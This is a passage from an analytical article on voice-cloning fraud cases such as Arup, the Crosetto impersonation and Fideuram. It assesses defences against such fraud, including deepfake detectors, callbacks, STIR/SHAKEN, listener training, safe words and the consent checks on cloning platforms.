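Individual cases are stronger evidence that criminals use synthetic voices in large thefts. The engineering company Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that fraudsters had used "fake voices and images" against it. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and later sent $25.6 million in 15 transactions. Because the call used video as well as audio, it is hard to say how much the fake voices contributed.

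In February 2025, prosecutors in Milan were investigating two people over calls that used AI to imitate the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reported that the callers asked business leaders for money to free journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. The fraudsters targeted Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli, among others, but officials believed that only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, had paid, according to StratNews Global. Police found and froze nearly €1 million of his money. This case is much better documented than either theft in the 2023 report because it has a named victim, a public investigation and a traced payment.

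The largest recent case involves Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Its chairman believed a fraudulent request and told the finance department to make several transfers to foreign accounts, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). PCWPlus' *Közel 100 millió dollárt csaltak ki Olaszország egyik vezető bankjából*, a Hungarian summary of the Reuters story, puts the loss at about €95 million. The fraudsters posed as Intesa's chief executive on WhatsApp and used AI to copy the voice of a well-known lawyer. The 2020 theft was very similar, but there the familiar voice was the boss's and the lawyer made his request in writing. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the use of cloning is less firmly established than in the Crosetto case.

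## The defences the report recommended and how they hold up

Insikt Group sorted its 24 recommendations by type of fraud, which scatters similar ideas and puts some of the best advice under an unhelpful heading. They are easier to judge when grouped by what they check. Some check the sound of the call, some the identity of the caller, and some the telephone line. The rest mostly concern training people and policing the cloning platforms.

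### Checking the audio

Recorded Future told banks that they "must implement real-time voice analysis software" to distinguish cloned voices from real ones. It also suggested liveness detection, which checks that speech comes from a live speaker rather than a recording or synthesiser. To counter disinformation, it advised organisations to use open-source or commercial tools to monitor recordings for unnatural pauses and inflections.

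A detector learns from examples of real and synthetic speech, then scores each new recording for traces that speech generators leave. It can't catch a human mimic, and it may miss clones from a generator that wasn't in its training examples. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) points out that attackers can choose such a generator. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the performance scores of leading audio detectors fell by about half when researchers tested them on real deepfakes collected in 2024. *AUDETER* (2025) found that detectors also do poorly on unfamiliar recordings of real people.

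Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* ranks detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 speech generators. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) gives the 29 October 2026 results for 28 systems. Anyone can download 11 of these, but nine of the 11 scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would score 50%. This counts against the open-source tools Insikt Group suggested. Most of the commercial products did much better, but their results varied widely. The two leaders made three errors each, while Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes and Reality Defender's wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real speech it accepted as input.

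Selvarajan and colleagues work for the company that came first. Most commercial vendors ran their own detectors and sent in the answers, and Podonos marked them against a private key. The real clips came from three public collections that speech researchers often use for training, so some detectors may have had an advantage on them. Podonos had published no results for telephone audio, the kind of audio that matters most to a bank's call centre.

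Fakes are harder to detect on phone calls because networks compress the sound. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains that detectors often rely on traces above 8 kHz, which this compression discards. One detector, *SENTRY* (2026), had an equal-error rate (the error rate when it is set to miss fakes and flag real speech equally often) of 1.25% on high-quality audio and 5.05% through a telephone channel. The two tests used different speakers and generators, so the telephone channel may not account for the whole gap.

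The most realistic test comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 participants phone call-centre agents and play both honest customers and fraudsters, using ten speech generators between them. Detectors trained on the usual research data did badly. After the researchers added speech that had passed through real phone calls, and other processed speech, to the training data, their best all-round system caught 88.2% of clones fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine speech.

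A false-alarm rate of 1% is a serious problem when clones are rare, because most alarms will be false. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, 100 of them with cloned voices, and its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so only 0.94% of its alarms are correct. A detector that caught every clone and flagged just 0.1% of genuine calls would still raise about ten false alarms for each correct one.

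Using the detector on fewer, riskier calls helps more. If all 100 clones were among 10,000 requests to move large sums, the original detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm would then justify a second check, but not accusing the customer of fraud. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many calls to banks use clones.

Liveness detection can stop a prepared recording by asking the caller to repeat a random phrase. But a text-to-speech tool can produce the phrase within seconds, and real-time cloning lets a live fraudster answer at normal speed. The system then has to find traces of synthesis, which is difficult for the reasons just described.

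### Checking the person

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two or more independent proofs of identity, should still work as voice cloning improves, because a password or hardware key doesn't depend on how someone sounds. Criminals have to defeat each proof separately. They can get codes sent by text message by tricking people into reading them out or hijacking the phone number. A modern hardware key is much harder to get round because it won't respond to a fake website.

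Insikt Group also suggested combining voice with another biometric, such as a face or fingerprint. A face adds less protection than it seems to, because criminals can fake faces as well as voices, as they did in the Arup fraud. A fingerprint checked by the customer's own phone is better, since the criminal would also need the phone.

The report's first recommendation against executive impersonation was to make executives use multi-factor authentication (MFA). This makes it harder for a criminal to take over an executive's email and send a message that backs up the fake call. But MFA doesn't verify the caller's identity, because the caller doesn't log in to anything.

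Calling back is a much stronger defence. The employee hangs up and rings a number the company already had on file, so the quality of the clone doesn't matter. Insikt Group gave this advice only for family emergencies, although it is at least as useful to a finance department. It told readers to call "from a known phone number", but the number they dial is the one that matters.

Criminals can get past this check by hijacking the real person's number, and one of the call centres Group-IB found in 2025 specialised in that. More often they try to prevent the call by saying that the deal is secret or the boss will be unreachable. A company therefore needs a rule that staff don't pay until they have reached the boss, however urgent the payment seems.

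Insikt Group was mistaken in saying that giving executives "unique voiceprints" would make their voices harder to replicate. A voiceprint only helps software to recognise a voice, and a cloning tool can still work from recordings already online. A voiceprint may expose a poor human mimic, but it is a weak defence against a good clone, because developers often judge a clone by how closely speaker-verification software matches it to the original, as *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes. Insikt Group made the same mistake about "voice signatures" for musicians and other creators.

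### What happened to voice authentication

Some banks kept voice authentication after the report. In November 2024 the BBC reporter Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, whose check Joseph Cox had beaten in February 2023.

Banks have also bought detectors to protect their phone lines, according to Selvarajan and colleagues, who sell such detectors. Customers keep the convenience of voice authentication, but the bank's security then depends on software that has to keep up with new voice generators.

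The clearest official rule in the United States dates from 2017, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology told federal agencies to accept a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a hardware key, partly because biometric characteristics are not secret. It kept that rule when it revised its guidelines in 2025. Banks don't have to follow it, but a bank that did would not let a customer into an account with only a voice and a date of birth.

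### Checking the line

STIR/SHAKEN is a telephone-network standard that makes it harder to display a false caller number. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's phone company checks it. The signature carries one of three ratings:

| Rating | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number |
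| B | It knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number |
| C | It received the call from another network and can vouch only for where the call entered its own |

These ratings don't verify who is speaking, so a fraudster with a cloned voice and a legitimately rented number can get an A. The impostor in the Ferrari case made an excuse for using a different number. Older telephone equipment can also drop the signature before the call arrives.

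The system depends on phone companies being honest and careful. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, was fined $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, $1 million. The Federal Communications Commission found that Lingo had given the calls an A rating although they displayed somebody else's number.

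Insikt Group recommended STIR/SHAKEN against callback scams, but the standard is not especially useful there. Callback scammers want the victim to ring the displayed number, so they may well have the right to use it. The standard is more helpful against someone who displays a bank's number to make a fake call convincing. Phone companies, rather than the organisations the report addressed, also have to do most of the work of implementing it.

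Call-pattern monitoring works better against callback scams, because hundreds of calls that end after one ring are easy to spot. Call blocking stops calls from numbers that people have already reported, until the scammers switch to new ones. Neither is likely to catch a single, carefully planned call to a finance director.

### Teaching people to listen

Barrington and colleagues published a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested how well people recognise cloned voices. One of the researchers was Hany Farid, whose warning about false audio and share prices appeared in Insikt Group's report. The team used ElevenLabs' instant tool to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each, and recruited 604 listeners online.

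In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not know that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83.3% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" every time.

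In the second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and decided whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, and about a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. The participants knew to look for fakes and had nothing else to worry about, unlike a parent who has just heard that their child is in trouble. But they were listening to strangers, whereas a parent might notice a wrong phrase or habit of speech in a clone of their child.

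Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found a similar 61.3% accuracy on clips from commercial services. Their online game collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Between the 2021 version of the game and this one, accuracy on all fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers think people have become more suspicious of everything they hear. Some of the fall may come from the clips, because the two versions did not use the same real recordings.

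Practice seems to help only a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, with the answer shown after each round, though the people who kept playing may have been better listeners to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of labelled examples. Their ability to tell the voices apart did not improve significantly, but they became more likely to call any voice AI. Bank staff who responded to training in the same way would doubt more genuine customers.

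### Questions and safe words

Insikt Group advised people to ask callers specific personal questions "since voice cloning cannot be used in real-time". This defence is weaker now because a fraudster can hear the question and reply in the cloned voice.

Barrington and colleagues still suggest asking open-ended questions, because listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech and 76.7% for unscripted. The researchers could not separate the effects of length and scripting, and they made the clones from transcripts of real, spontaneous answers, not from a fraudster's conversation. The advice is reasonable for someone already on the phone, but a fluent answer shouldn't reassure them.

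A question can still test what the caller knows, but the answer has to be private, since a fraudster may find a pet's name on social media or a date of birth in stolen data. The Ferrari executive stopped the impostor by asking such a question.

A family safe word works the same way, and nobody has to think of a good question in a panic. Insikt Group linked to a page about safe words but did not include them in its recommendations. The person who receives the call should ask for the word and never offer it, or a fraudster could learn it by pretending to check on them. A frightened relative may forget the word, so the family still needs to be able to hang up and call back.

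### What the platforms now require

The report asked developers to enforce rules against false or misleading recordings and to punish users who broke them. Such rules take effect after someone has made the audio. A consent check can stop an unauthorised clone before then, but only if it involves the person whose voice is being cloned.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, tested six voice cloning products in 2025. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, reports that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a spoken consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to bypass.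 Resemble AI required a live recording of the voice, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer, NBC Miami reported.

Speechify has since tightened its rules for developers. The speaker must now read out a phrase issued by the company, and software checks both the words and whether the voice matches the one being cloned. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* says the company switched off the old declaration, which needed only a name and an email address, on 23 September 2026. The new check should stop someone who has only an old recording of the victim, but it may not stop someone who uses another cloning tool to read the phrase. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* acknowledges the same weakness in a similar proposal.

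ElevenLabs applies its strictest check to professional voice clones, the product a fraudster needs least. The company says that these clones require at least 30 minutes of audio and that users must read a prompt aloud within a short time limit to prove the voice is their own. An instant clone needs only a minute or two of good audio, and ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* tells users only to confirm that they have the right and consent to make it. The company also says that it can trace all generated audio to the user responsible and that it blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices. Blocking famous voices may prevent a fake presidential speech, but it is unlikely to stop a fraudster from cloning a private person's voice, such as that of a victim's grandson.

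Smaller developers have the same gap. According to *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish speech system, the only safeguard on the system's instant clones is the user's statement of consent. Criminals also don't have to use a company's service. For their experiment, Yang and colleagues cloned voices with GPT-SoVITS, an open-source program that needs little computing power and only a short sample.

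### Whether education should come first

There is a good case for putting education first and treating the fight against abuse of the technology as a long-term goal, as Insikt Group did. Companies can start training people immediately, and a habit of calling back works against every cloning tool, human mimics, and the automated callers of 2025 and 2026 that don't copy anyone's voice. Families have no security department, so education is most of the defence available to them.

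The listening studies show that teaching people to hear the difference between real and cloned voices is a poor use of their time. Teaching them to hang up and call back is more useful because it doesn't depend on hearing that difference. Insikt Group recommended both kinds of training without saying which mattered more.

For companies, changing procedures is safer than relying on training alone. The victims in the largest frauds were often senior people who could order transfers on their own authority, including the head of the British energy firm and the chairman of Fideuram. A well-trained finance clerk may still obey a chairman who sincerely believes the request. If every large transfer needs a call to a known number and approval from a second person who checks it independently, the fraudster has to deceive more than one person. The report advised companies to write guidelines for verifying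 callers but did not recommend a second approval. Both checks slow down honest payments, so it makes sense to limit them to large sums, new recipients and changed bank details.

Changes to the platforms would protect people who never receive training. They wouldn't apply to open-source software, but they can make fraudsters use tools that take more effort or give worse results, as happened when ElevenLabs restricted cloning in 2023. Some of these changes can be made soon. Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice of the new consent check because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability.
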